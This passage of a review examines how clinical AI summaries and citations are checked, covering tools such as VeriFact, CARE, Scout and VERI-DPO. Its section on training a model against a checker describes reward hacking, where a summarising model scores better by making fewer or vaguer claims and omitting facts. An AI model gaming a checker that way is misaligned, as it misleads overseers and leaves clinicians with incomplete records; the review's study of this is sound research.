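Bedi and colleagues tested CARE with three clinicians, all co-authors, who reviewed 75 summaries, 37 of them with flags. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences with CARE and 47% without it. The flags don't seem to explain the difference, because with CARE they edited 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones.

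The share of omissions "covered" rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with no increase in review time, but an omission counted as covered if CARE highlighted it, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). According to an automated check, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups.

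This is weak evidence against flags. The study was small, and the clinicians had to read the whole source, so they needed warnings less than someone who would otherwise read only the summary. The study also didn't compare flags with links, which could work well together because readers could use flags to decide which claims to check and links to find the relevant source text. Researchers could test this by giving every reader links but only half the readers flags, then counting the planted errors each group corrects. They should count errors in unflagged sentences separately, because readers may assume those sentences are safe. In CARE's test on hospital admissions, 12.8% of the summaries still contained an unsupported sentence without a flag.

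## Whether cited sources support medical claims: SourceCheckup and VeriFact

CARE's flags come from a language model that checks whether a source supports each claim. A reliable model could do much of the checking before a clinician sees the text. SourceCheckup uses a language model to check answers to medical questions against the web pages they cite, and VeriFact uses one to check hospital summaries against the patient's record.

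### SourceCheckup

Four Stanford researchers, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou, describe their system in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. The system generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, articles in UpToDate (a reference work for physicians) and posts on a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
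3. The system splits the answer into single statements and fetches the sources.
4. GPT-4 judges whether at least one of the sources supports each statement.

Physicians also judged hundreds of statements, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favors GPT-4 because a consensus is easier to match than the judgment of a single physician, whose own mistakes count as disagreements.

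The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which gave over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for the best model, GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in any of the cited sources, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. The other four did worse, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers had full support. Those four also gave many links to pages that didn't exist, a problem that web search removed. These figures come from the February 2024 preprint of the study, which was published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. All five models are now obsolete.

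The rule in step 4 counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer backs it, even if a reader would look for the evidence in a different source. This is lenient, but the rule can also be too strict, because a statement that needs two sources together may fail.

One of GPT-4's unsupported statements was that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, although the cited source had concluded the opposite. Another recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type in which the current flows one way, but the cited source discussed only biphasic machines. The advice was probably right despite the wrong citation, because 360 joules is the usual dose for a monophasic machine. SourceCheckup counts both statements as failures, although only the first would mislead a reader who didn't open the source.

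Support also depended on the type of question. Only 30% of the answers GPT-4 with web search gave to Reddit questions were fully supported. The researchers conclude that the models do worst for patients, who most need reliable sources, but they also note that many Reddit questions have no clear answer, which makes a supporting page harder to find. Clinicians' questions are probably closer to the UpToDate set, where the model did better.

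### Why whole answers do worse than single claims

An answer is fully supported only if every claim in it is supported. If each claim is supported with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims is fully supported with probability pⁿ. This probability is 74% for 30 claims with p = 99%, and 17% for five claims with p = 70%.

GPT-4 with web search did much better than 17%, with full support for just over half of its answers. Some answers were probably short, which would help, but unsupported statements also seem to cluster in the same answers. For example, 100 answers with five statements each might contain 150 unsupported statements. If 50 of those answers were fully supported, the other 50 would average three unsupported statements each. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has reason to doubt the rest of it.

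So neither rate can replace the other. The claim-level rate helps predict how much work checking will take, while the answer-level rate is the chance that a reader who checks nothing will come across an unsupported claim.

### Audits in 2026

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health misinformation, stresses that a source can exist without supporting the claim. Recent audits differ in whether they test that the source exists or that it supports the claim, and their headline figures are easy to misread.

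In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) examine how GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assessed 97 randomised trials for risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort a trial's result. The standard tool for this, RoB 2, consists of specific questions, such as whether the people enrolling patients could have known which treatment came next. They report that evidence supported only 60–65% of the models' output. Ashoo takes these rates as a sign of how much validation the models' conclusions need, but the models were not answering clinical questions or citing anything.

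Each model read the trial report, answered the questions and explained its answers. Software then searched the report for the five passages that best matched each question, answer and explanation, and GPT-5 judged whether those passages supported the answer. The abstract gives 90–98% agreement between the models and human reviewers about the direction of the risk, but agreement was only about 80% in two of the five areas of bias. GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers on the overall verdict for every trial, but the passages supported only 63% of those verdicts.

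A large part of that gap may come from the method. The share of supported answers rose steadily as the judge received one, three and then five passages, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the trial report. Some correct answers also have no supporting passage, such as the answer that a report gives no information about missing data. An overall verdict is also unlikely to appear in the report, because it follows from the answers to the individual questions. The study is good evidence that a correct judgement can be hard to trace to a passage, but it does not show that 35% of what GPT-5 tells a doctor is invented.

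The researchers also measured how similar each explanation was in meaning to the retrieved passages. The median similarity was 0.49 for supported answers and 0.46 for the others. I estimate from the reported effect size that a randomly chosen supported answer would have a higher similarity than one of the others only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tool that adds post-hoc citations by similarity can therefore attach a close match to an unsupported claim nearly as easily as to a supported one.

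The second audit tests whether references lead to the right paper. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on. The researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found problems in 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

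Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications. In 77%, the reference gave a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they never made, but they are easier to spot than that suggests, because a reader who follows the number finds the wrong paper and will usually notice from the title. The study, as summarised, doesn't show how often the right paper failed to support the claim, so its error rates can't be compared with SourceCheckup's.

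The proposed remedy is chain-of-verification, in which a model poses questions about a draft, answers them separately and uses the answers to find mistakes. On 270 references that experts had already checked, it caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. A journal or a vendor could use this now. It may not work as well for judging whether a source supports a claim, because comparing a reference with an index entry is much easier than deciding whether a trial backs a treatment claim. Repairing citations automatically also looks feasible. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, an April 2026 preprint, adding a verification and repair stage to an AI research system raised its citation integrity score from 40.0 to 90.9.

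A bad reference can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on 203 orthopaedic exam questions, and it got 44 wrong. Half of the wrong answers had fabricated or misrepresented references, compared with 7 of 44 correct answers. If those rates held across all 203 questions, about 47% of the answers with a bad reference would be wrong, compared with 14% of those with a good one. Checking references is therefore worthwhile, but it would still miss some wrong answers.

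### VeriFact: checking a summary against the record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker for the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. It needs no citations in the text, because it finds the evidence itself:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the narrative as short statements that each make one claim. In another version, software simply splits the narrative into sentences.
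2. The system breaks all of the patient's other notes into facts in the same way and stores them in a searchable database.
3. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, with the date, type and author of the note each one came from.
4. The language model compares the statement with these facts and gives a verdict and a reason.

VeriFact gives each statement one of three verdicts. "Supported" means the record fully backs the statement. "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or backs only part of it. "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention it, so the statement may be invented, or the writer may have known it from elsewhere.

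In one example, VeriFact checked an AI summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct and found support for 27 of its 30 statements. One of the other three was that he was intubated (given a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, he was intubated for a procedure and the tube came out shortly afterwards. The false explanation is plausible for a patient in septic shock, and it would make his illness sound worse to the next doctor.

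Splitting text into statements can introduce errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, which together showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eyes. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, although that test doesn't examine the eyes.

### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

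To test the system, 25 clinicians judged statements from the hospital stays of 100 patients, with three clinicians for each statement. Every patient had two narratives, the original by a doctor and a new one by Llama. The majority verdict became the reference, and further physicians settled the cases in which all three disagreed. The final dataset, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, has 13,070 statements. (The preprint, from which the figures below come, had 13,290.)

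In the preprint, VeriFact's highest agreement with the reference was 92.7%, for whole sentences, while clinicians' highest agreement with each other was 88.5%, for short statements. The preprint suggests that VeriFact therefore exceeds the average clinician's ability, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Besides covering different units of text, they compare VeriFact with a majority verdict and clinicians with individual colleagues. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives VeriFact's agreement as 93.2% in the version published in *NEJM AI*.

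We can estimate how often a fourth clinician would agree with the majority of three. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and each clinician is right with probability p and makes mistakes independently. Two clinicians then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 88.5% when p is about 94%. A majority of three such clinicians is right about 99% of the time, and a fourth would agree with it about 93% of the time. But if clinicians disagree only about statements that are a toss-up for everyone, a fourth would agree with the majority just 88.5% of the time, as often as with any one colleague. The true figure is probably between 88.5% and 93%.

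| AI-written text | Two clinicians agree | A fourth clinician agrees with the majority (estimate) | VeriFact agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short statements | 88.5% | 88.5–93% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 85–90% | 92.7% |

By this measure, VeriFact is about as good as a clinician or slightly worse on short statements, and better than a clinician on sentences. Its figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many settings. Still, matching clinicians at this task with an open model from 2024 is impressive, and a current model would probably do better.

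But a system can reach high agreement without finding errors. If 90% of the statements in a summary are supported, as in the bile duct example, a checker that approved everything would reach 90% agreement. With one of its best settings, VeriFact never gave a sentence in the AI summaries the verdict "Not Addressed", which is meant for invented content. It tends to use "Not Supported" instead, which would still alert a reader, but for the wrong reason.

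The clinicians also had trouble identifying errors. When at least one of the three called a statement in the AI summaries "Not Supported", average agreement between pairs was 31–34%, about what results when one clinician objects and the other two agree with each other. The published figures suggest that all three objected to fewer than one in ten of these statements. Some objections may have been mistakes, and others may have been correct but outvoted. A checker that learns from the majority's verdicts could therefore miss the same errors that most clinicians miss.

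### What a checker can take over from the reader

Automatic checking saves the most time when the evidence is slow to find. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on their verdicts, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, checking a 30-statement summary against the record would take over an hour, which is more time than ward doctors have. With VeriFact, they could read only the few statements it flags and the facts behind each verdict.

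It also retrieves facts that bear on a claim whether or not they agree with it. For the intubated patient, it found the nurses' lines that contradicted the summary. A citation tool that searches only for support might instead have linked the claim to a note about his septic shock. Systems can also use the verdicts to correct the text before anyone reads it, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes.

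But VeriFact treats the record as true, so a mistaken or outdated note can still support a false claim. It also flags true information that is missing from the record. On the doctors' own narratives, which drew on conversations and on notes missing from the research database, agreement with the reference was only about 79%, even with the two negative verdicts merged. If a doctor adds something the patient said at the bedside to an AI draft, VeriFact may flag it, and such false alarms make readers lose patience with a hospital tool. Like citations, VeriFact can't detect omissions.

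### Training a model against a checker

Failing to detect omissions is a more serious problem when developers use a checker to train the model that writes the text. If the model is rewarded for making fewer unsupported claims, it can raise its score by making fewer claims or vaguer ones.

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a method called VERI-DPO. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write eight summaries from each set of excerpts from a patient's notes. A checker trained on VeriFact's dataset then labelled every claim. The researchers picked a better and a worse summary from each set of eight and trained the model to favour the better one.

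The choice of the better summary is where omission can creep in. Let A, B and C be the numbers of claims that the checker labels Supported, Not Supported and Not Addressed, and let n be their total. A simple score per claim is

(A − 3B − 0.5C) / n

VERI-DPO instead uses

A − 3B − 0.5C + 0.25 × min(n, 12)

with further deductions for repetition and for remarks about the summary itself. Here is how the two scores treat a pair of invented summaries, neither of which has any Not Addressed claims:

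| Summary | Supported | Not Supported | Score per claim | VERI-DPO's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 11 | 1 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Brief | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.75 |

The brief summary gets the better score per claim, even though it leaves out eight supported claims to avoid one error, while the detailed summary gets the better VERI-DPO score. However, VERI-DPO would discard this pair, because it only accepts pairs whose claim counts differ by at most six. It also requires the better summary to have at most two Not Supported claims, and the worse one to have at least one that the checker flags with high confidence.

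Those confident flags were unreliable for individual claims. In a test on separate patients, about 8% of claims were Not Supported. The flags were right 29% of the time and caught 18% of those claims. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker would flag about 50, of which 14 would be real errors, and would miss another 66. A doctor who received these flags one by one would soon learn to ignore them. The checker is useful for training because the researchers compare whole summaries, where many weak signals add up. On average, the better summaries had 0.5 claims that the checker labelled Not Supported, and the worse ones had 4.8.

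The researchers tested the trained model on 20 patients it had not seen, with GPT-4o as a second judge. They also repeated the training three times with the controls and three times without the ones for coverage and repetition:

| Model | Not Supported, by the training checker | Not Supported, by GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
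| VERI-DPO, main version | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 |
| All controls, average of three runs | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 |
| Without those controls, average of three runs | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 |

The main version cut the Not Supported rate by 82% according to the checker used in training, but by only 45% according to GPT-4o. ALCE's automatic score also exaggerated improvement once the researchers used it to select answers. A vendor that trains against a checker should therefore report results from a different one, and preferably from clinicians. For VERI-DPO, two researchers in clinical text generation, neither a practising clinician, compared summaries without knowing which model had written them. They preferred VERI-DPO's summaries for factual faithfulness in 56 of 100 assessments and the original model's in 18. For keeping important information, the count was 47 to 20.

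Dropping the controls made the summaries modestly worse, with more errors and fewer supported claims. The summaries still had slightly more supported claims than before training, so the model had not learned to say as little as possible. But the training pairs did encourage it to make fewer claims, because the better summary had on average 1.6 fewer than the worse one. Training for longer, or with a model more capable of finding shortcuts, might have made the problem worse.

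The gains were also much smaller on summaries for 1,000 patients from a newer version of the hospital database. The Not Supported rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2% according to GPT-4o, with about ten claims per summary before and after. The share of summaries with at least one such claim fell from 58.5% to 54.4%. With the training checker, the rates for the same claims were 1.9% and 0.9%, so any published rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on which judge is used.

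VERI-DPO's control counts claims without weighing their importance. If a summary replaces a severe penicillin allergy with a normal chest X-ray, its number of supported claims and its score stay the same. To keep important facts in the summaries, the developers would need clinicians to list the facts that each training summary must contain, and would have to penalise the model for omitting any of them. That is expensive, and the clinicians may not agree on the list for a long record.

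## Source links in record-summary tools: a usability study and the Scout trial

An automatic checker can flag doubtful claims, but a clinician still has to decide what to believe, so several hospital tools link the claims in a summary to the patient's record. Parambath and colleagues asked 46 clinicians to try one such tool, the click-to-inspect interface. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues timed 20 staff at Duke Health in North Carolina working with and without an assistant that cites the record. Neither team measured whether the links helped anyone catch an error.

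### How click-to-inspect chooses a sentence

The software behind click-to-inspect writes each summary sentence from a single note and keeps track of which note it was. When a reader clicks on the sentence, the interface opens that note at the best-matching line. It finds the line in four steps:

1. It splits the note into sentences, without expanding abbreviations or correcting spelling.
2. An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 converts each of these sentences, and the summary sentence, into a list of numbers.
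3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and every sentence in the note.
4. It links to the sentence with the highest similarity. If that similarity is 0.70 or more, it classes the summary sentence as "verified", and otherwise as "unverified". The reader can click on the sentence in either case.

Searching only the note that the model used is a good idea because, if the model misreads today's apixaban dose, the software can't link the error to an old letter that happens to match it. But the design rules out claims that combine notes, such as "her creatinine has doubled since January", unless one note already makes the comparison. It also shows only one sentence when a claim rests on several. Participants said a single location was enough, though they might have disagreed if they had needed two sentences to check a claim.

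### Why "verified" does not mean supported

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. For lists *a* and *b*, it is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose a summary reads, "The patient has a history of deep vein thrombosis" (a blood clot, usually in the leg), but the note reads, "The patient has no history of deep vein thrombosis." We can calculate their similarity by hand if we replace the embedding with a word count, which gives each sentence a 1 for every word it contains and a 0 for every word it doesn't. Each sentence has nine words, and they share eight. The similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or 0.89. This is well above 0.70, so the software would class the summary's sentence as verified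 even though it states the opposite of the note.

Now suppose the patient did have a clot, and the note says, "Left leg DVT in 2019, treated with warfarin." This supports the summary, but the two sentences share no words, so their similarity is 0.

A real embedding model does better than a word count. It has learned that "DVT" and "deep vein thrombosis" appear in similar texts, so it would give the supporting sentence a score well above 0. But this training does little to separate a statement from its denial, since both are about thrombosis in the same patient. Parambath and colleagues did not test negated sentences, so nobody knows how often their interface would make this mistake. Clinical notes contain many negated sentences, because doctors routinely record what they looked for and did not find.

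The link may still be useful, because a reader who clicks on the false sentence will see the word "no" highlighted in context and can correct the summary. The harm comes from the label, which gives the reader a reason not to click. Participants praised the lack of confidence indicators in the summary, so the label was probably not prominent in this study. A vendor that displayed it as a green tick would encourage readers to skip some of the sentences that most need checking.

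The developers set the threshold at 0.70 after clinicians judged which matches were meaningful, and they describe this as calibration, not formal validation. The threshold doesn't solve the problem, because raising it would reject more correct paraphrases before it rejected a sentence that differs from its source by one word.

Similarity works better for finding passages that a more capable judge can then assess. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe a check of this kind for ChatEHR, Stanford's record assistant. Their software cuts the summary and the record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters and uses cosine similarity to fetch up to 200 pieces of the record for each piece of the summary. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads them and decides whether they support the facts in the summary. The model can also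 be wrong, but it is at least judging support rather than similarity.

### What 46 clinicians thought of it

Parambath and colleagues held half-hour video sessions between November 2023 and January 2024. The participants ranged from medical students to senior physicians. They talked through what they were doing as they read summaries of two invented patient charts, one covering an emergency visit for an ankle injury and the other several years of outpatient care.

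The participants liked the interface. Its average score on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, was 86.25 (95% confidence interval 84.0 to 88.5), compared with around 68 for most software. When asked how likely they were to recommend it, 22 of the 46 gave a 9 or 10 out of 10, and six gave 6 or less. Subtracting the second percentage from the first gives a net promoter score of 35.

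Participants also said that jumping to the exact line with one click saved them time compared with scrolling through a whole note. That is very plausible, but the researchers did not time them, and the study had no comparison group using links to whole notes. The researchers also did not measure how accurately participants verified claims or how many unsupported statements they detected. Parambath and colleagues say the study can't show whether the interface helps clinicians find errors.

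The study would have been a poor test of that anyway, because the developers had already refined the summaries with clinicians' feedback to make them realistic, and the paper doesn't mention any planted errors. A reader who checks five correct sentences and finds a matching line for each will naturally be pleased with the interface, but might have been just as pleased with one that failed on the sixth.

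Two of the three authors are cofounders of Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface, and all three own shares in it. One of the cofounders also helped collect the data. The authors disclose all this, and developers normally run usability tests during design. Still, the high ratings deserve less weight because people tend to be kind about a product when talking to its makers.

The preference for a clean page also deserves some caution, because what clinicians find comfortable to read may not be what helps them most when a summary is wrong. Participants said they could read without interruption because there were no citation markers or confidence scores. But a warning has to interrupt the reader to work, and Qazi and colleagues found that physicians reasoned better with a package of warnings that included traffic lights.

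### The Scout trial

Scout, which Duke Health built for its own staff, answers questions about a patient by searching the record. A language model plans the search and sends out helper programs to fetch notes, laboratory results or prescriptions. Each helper returns an identifier with every item it retrieves, and the final answer cites those items claim by claim. If a claim is based on a note, the reader can open an "evidence card" showing the relevant passage. Scout collects its sources before it writes the answer, whereas click-to-inspect looks for the source sentence afterwards.

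For the trial, seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a form for participants to fill in and chose ten patients' charts. In oncology, for instance, participants had to prepare a patient's case for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on treatment. They had to find the type and stage of the cancer, where it was active, and every previous treatment with its dates.

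The 20 participants were doctors, nurses, physician assistants and other staff who routinely do this work, and none of them knew the patients. Each completed ten cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system. The advantage of this crossover design is that each participant serves as their own comparison. The trial's 200 cases are therefore 200 completed forms about 70 patients.

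A form took an average of 9.67 minutes with the record system alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31% to 44%). These averages are geometric means, which a few very slow cases affect less than they would an ordinary average. The time with Scout included typing the request, waiting for the answer and checking it. Participants also reported a lower workload with Scout, by 8.7 points out of 100.

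The physician who had written each form then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participant had produced them:

| Quality | Record system alone | With Scout | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | 0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | 0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point. The test for this, called non-inferiority, requires the whole confidence interval to lie above −0.5. All three measures passed, and completeness clearly improved.

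This is good evidence that Scout saves time without lowering average quality, but averages can hide rare bad errors. On the accuracy scale, 8 means no clinically significant errors and 4 means frequent errors and some invented information. If one form in 20 fell from 8 to 4 with Scout and the rest stayed the same, the average would drop by 0.20. That is just inside the confidence interval, so the trial was too small to rule it out.

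The scores also apply only to the finished forms, not to Scout's raw answers. A form that scored 8 for accuracy might have started as a draft worth a 6 that someone then checked carefully, or as a draft worth an 8 that no one checked.

Participants rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout, by 4.8 points out of 100, even though the graders found no decline. Gao, Balu and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves, and that participants may have been unsure how to verify the answers after only a brief training session. Judging by their self-ratings, the citations did not make these users overconfident. Whether they would have felt even less sure without the citations is unknown.

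### Why the trial can't show what the citations did

The group working without Scout lacked the citations, but it also lacked the automatic search and the drafted answer. The 3.64 minutes saved are the combined effect of all three. To separate them, we would need to know how long the forms take with a version of Scout that gives the same answers without links. Here are two invented possibilities that fit the trial equally well:

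| Time without links (invented) | Effect of search and drafting | Effect of links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 minutes | Saves 1.67 minutes | Save 1.97 minutes | 3.64 minutes saved |
| 5.00 minutes | Saves 4.67 minutes | Cost 1.03 minutes | 3.64 minutes saved |

In the first row, participants without links search the record to check Scout's claims, so adding links saves them time. In the second row, participants without links mostly trust the answer and submit it, so adding links slows them down because they start to check. The second result would look worse in a study of efficiency, but it might well be better for patients if participants used the extra minute to find errors.

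The gain in completeness shows that much of the benefit had little to do with links, which can't reveal omissions. The gain must have come mostly from Scout's search, which covered the chart more thoroughly than a person did while being timed.

Another complication is that the instructions let participants check Scout's answers with the evidence cards, Epic, or both. Someone who ignored every card and verified everything in Epic still counted as a Scout user.

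A fairer test would give everyone the same AI answers, with errors planted in them, and show the links to only half of the participants. Other trials of record summaries don't do this either. Veeva's *ai tool to reduce clinician documentation burden*, an entry in a trial registry, describes a comparison of the summary tool Evidently with no tool, much like the trial that NYU Langone has planned. Such trials help hospitals decide whether to buy a product, but they are less useful to the people designing it.

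### Scout's automatic judge

Gao, Balu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 check Scout's answers for all 70 patients, using a method adapted from VeriFact. The model first compared each piece of an answer with the passages Scout had cited for it. If these did not support everything, it checked again using the full text of the relevant documents. It raised 51 flags, 27 for hallucinations and 24 for statements that contradicted the record. Two-thirds of the answers had no flags.

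The researchers then checked the judge's work by hand for five patients, whose answers contained 187 claims:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 6 | 11 |

Eleven of the 17 flags were false alarms. In some cases the judge missed evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others it flagged a summary's wording or the absence of details that nobody had asked for. One of its explanations described a patient's gum disease as impossible to verify, then confirmed it from the problem list in the next sentence.

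If the same proportion held for all 51 flags, about 18 would be real, or one for every four answers. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five patients, but most of CARE's flags were also false alarms. The judge's approvals were much more reliable, though 170 correct approvals are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%.

Two of the six unsupported claims were factually correct but had the wrong citations. The others mainly involved symptoms that Scout had put in the wrong category and information that a later note contradicted. A citation does little to help clinicians catch outdated information, because it links to the old note.

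The judge's first step could have provided the share of answer pieces that the cited passages fully supported, a direct measure of citation recall in a working hospital tool. The researchers must have had this figure at some point, but the paper reports only the final verdicts, which also count evidence that Scout did not cite. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the trial about the quality of the finished forms, but almost nothing about the quality of the citations.

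Similar false alarms may have inflated Stanford's figures too. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR's summaries contain 2.33 unsupported claims each, based on 719 summaries from its first three months of general use. Duke took its judging prompts from the Stanford project, and if Stanford's judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's, the true figure would be about 0.8 per summary. But Stanford used a different model as the judge, so its false-alarm rate may have been different. The tasks also differed, soDuke's and Stanford's rates of unsupported claims are not a fair comparison of the products.

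### How often clinicians open the links

To catch a false claim through its link, a reader has to open the link and then notice the problem. If clinicians open the links for one false claim in ten and notice the problem in 80% of those, they catch 8% of the false claims. More precise citations could raise that to 10% at most, whereas getting clinicians to open twice as many links would raise it to 16%.

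The rate at which clinicians open sources in ordinary work is therefore one of the most important numbers for judging these tools, but the published reports on them don't give it, and neither do the two studies of source links. Parambath and colleagues let participants inspect as many sentences as they liked and recorded the sessions, but they don't report how many sentences anyone clicked. That count would have overstated everyday use anyway, because participants knew they were testing a verification tool and moderators asked them why they had checked particular statements. The Scout trial doesn't show everyday use either, because participants were instructed to verify their work.

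Duke's pilot was closer to everyday use. Between late September and the end of December 2025, 213 staff sent Scout 6,641 queries, more than half of them for a broad summary or review of a patient's chart. By the end, about 70 people were using it each week. The paper breaks down the users by profession and the queries by purpose, but doesn't report how often anyone opened an evidence card. Duke may be able to work that out from Scout's logs, which record all interactions.

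Users rated 277 of the answers, and 62.5% of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The ratings can't replace checking, because they cover only 4% of the queries and a user may give a fluent answer top marks without opening any sources.

Stanford's ChatEHR had more users but no source links. After its general release in September 2025, 1,075 people completed the training and held over 23,000 sessions in about three months. The training video stressed that users must verify the answers, but they had to search the chart to do so, because automatic citations were still only planned when Shah and colleagues wrote their report. Some users who knew consumer chatbots had expected citations from the start.

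Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they grow used to AI-written text. They recommend monitoring whether and how often users view source documents, but don't report those figures themselves. The warning is especially important because hospitals often justify these tools by the time they save. Stanford's own estimate of $2.2 million a year assumes that each query saves ten minutes of searching. A tool will appear to save more time if its users stop checking, so a hospital that tracks only time could mistake less checking for greater efficiency.

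A third deployment gives a similar picture. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people at a European university hospital used for 14,910 conversations over five months. Its abstract reports how often clinicians used the assistant and what for, but not whether they looked at the sources. Voluntary feedback dropped off once the tool became routine. Source checking might well drop off too, but it need not, because feedback helps the developers while checking helps the clinician.

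Counting clicks would be easy, but the total would be hard to interpret. A low count could mean that readers trust the summary too much, that they already know the patient, or that they check the chart without using the links. It would help to have reviewers identify the false claims in a sample of summaries, then see whether readers had opened the links for those claims more often than for true ones. If not, readers are choosing what to check no better than chance.

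### Results from UCLA

The largest trial of record summaries so far tested Epic's built-in tool at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) summarises the results, which the researchers posted as a preprint in August 2026. They assigned 284 outpatient clinicians either to have access to the tool or to work as usual for 90 days. The tool generated 74,474 summaries, and clinicians interacted with 14.2% of them overall. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third.

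The tool saved 1.2 seconds per encounter. Assuming one summary per encounter, that would be only about eight seconds per summary used, even if all the savings came from those summaries. Scout saved over three and a half minutes per form, but its users were test participants who had to complete a long form, whereas clinicians at UCLA could ignore the tool and mostly did.

Clinicians with the tool nevertheless reported a lower task load, by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale, and slightly less burnout. They knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. More than half (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, and the net promoter score was −22. Click-to-inspect scored 35 on the same measure. A favourable half-hour demonstration is a weak guide to how people will feel about a summary tool after three months of work. The products differ,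 so the gap doesn't show that source links make clinicians happier.

Yesil Science attributes the falling use to distrust and argues that worried clinicians have to double-check every summary. The reported figures don't establish this. Clinicians may have stopped using the summaries because the summaries were wrong or too long, or because they already knew most of their patients. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists task load, time, usability and patients' experience among its outcomes, but not whether clinicians checked the summaries by opening sources or whether they detected errors.

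The trial gives a rough upper limit on how often clinicians opened source links. If opening a link counts as interacting with a summary, they did so for at most 14.2% of summaries overall and 10.5% by the third month. But many of the other summaries probably went unread, so they couldn't have misled anyone. A hospital would learn more from the share of summaries that clinicians relied on without opening a source, which it could estimate by comparing the click logs with the notes clinicians wrote afterward.

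## Whether citations raise clinicians' trust: two randomised studies

Developers often propose source links to address doubts like those clinicians raised in the UCLA trial. Two randomised studies, both about cancer treatment, suggest that clinicians trust AI advice more when it comes with precise sources. In one, clinicians rated recommendations split into separate claims, each linked to a guideline. The other compared ChatGPT with a urology chatbot that shows its sources. Neither study's published summary reports whether trust rose for wrong advice as well as right.

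### How atomic fact-checking works

The linked claims come from atomic fact-checking, a method for correcting a model's answers to medical questions. An atomic fact is a single claim, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer". Vladika, Domres and colleagues describe the method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. They cut cancer guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens, each most of a printed page, and had GPT-4o work through five steps:

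1. The model answers the question from the seven passages most similar to it.
2. It splits its answer into facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, software retrieves the seven most similar passages, and the model judges the fact true or false. The question also counts as evidence, so the model doesn't reject a patient's age because no guideline mentions it.
4. The model rewrites the false facts and checks them again, up to three times.
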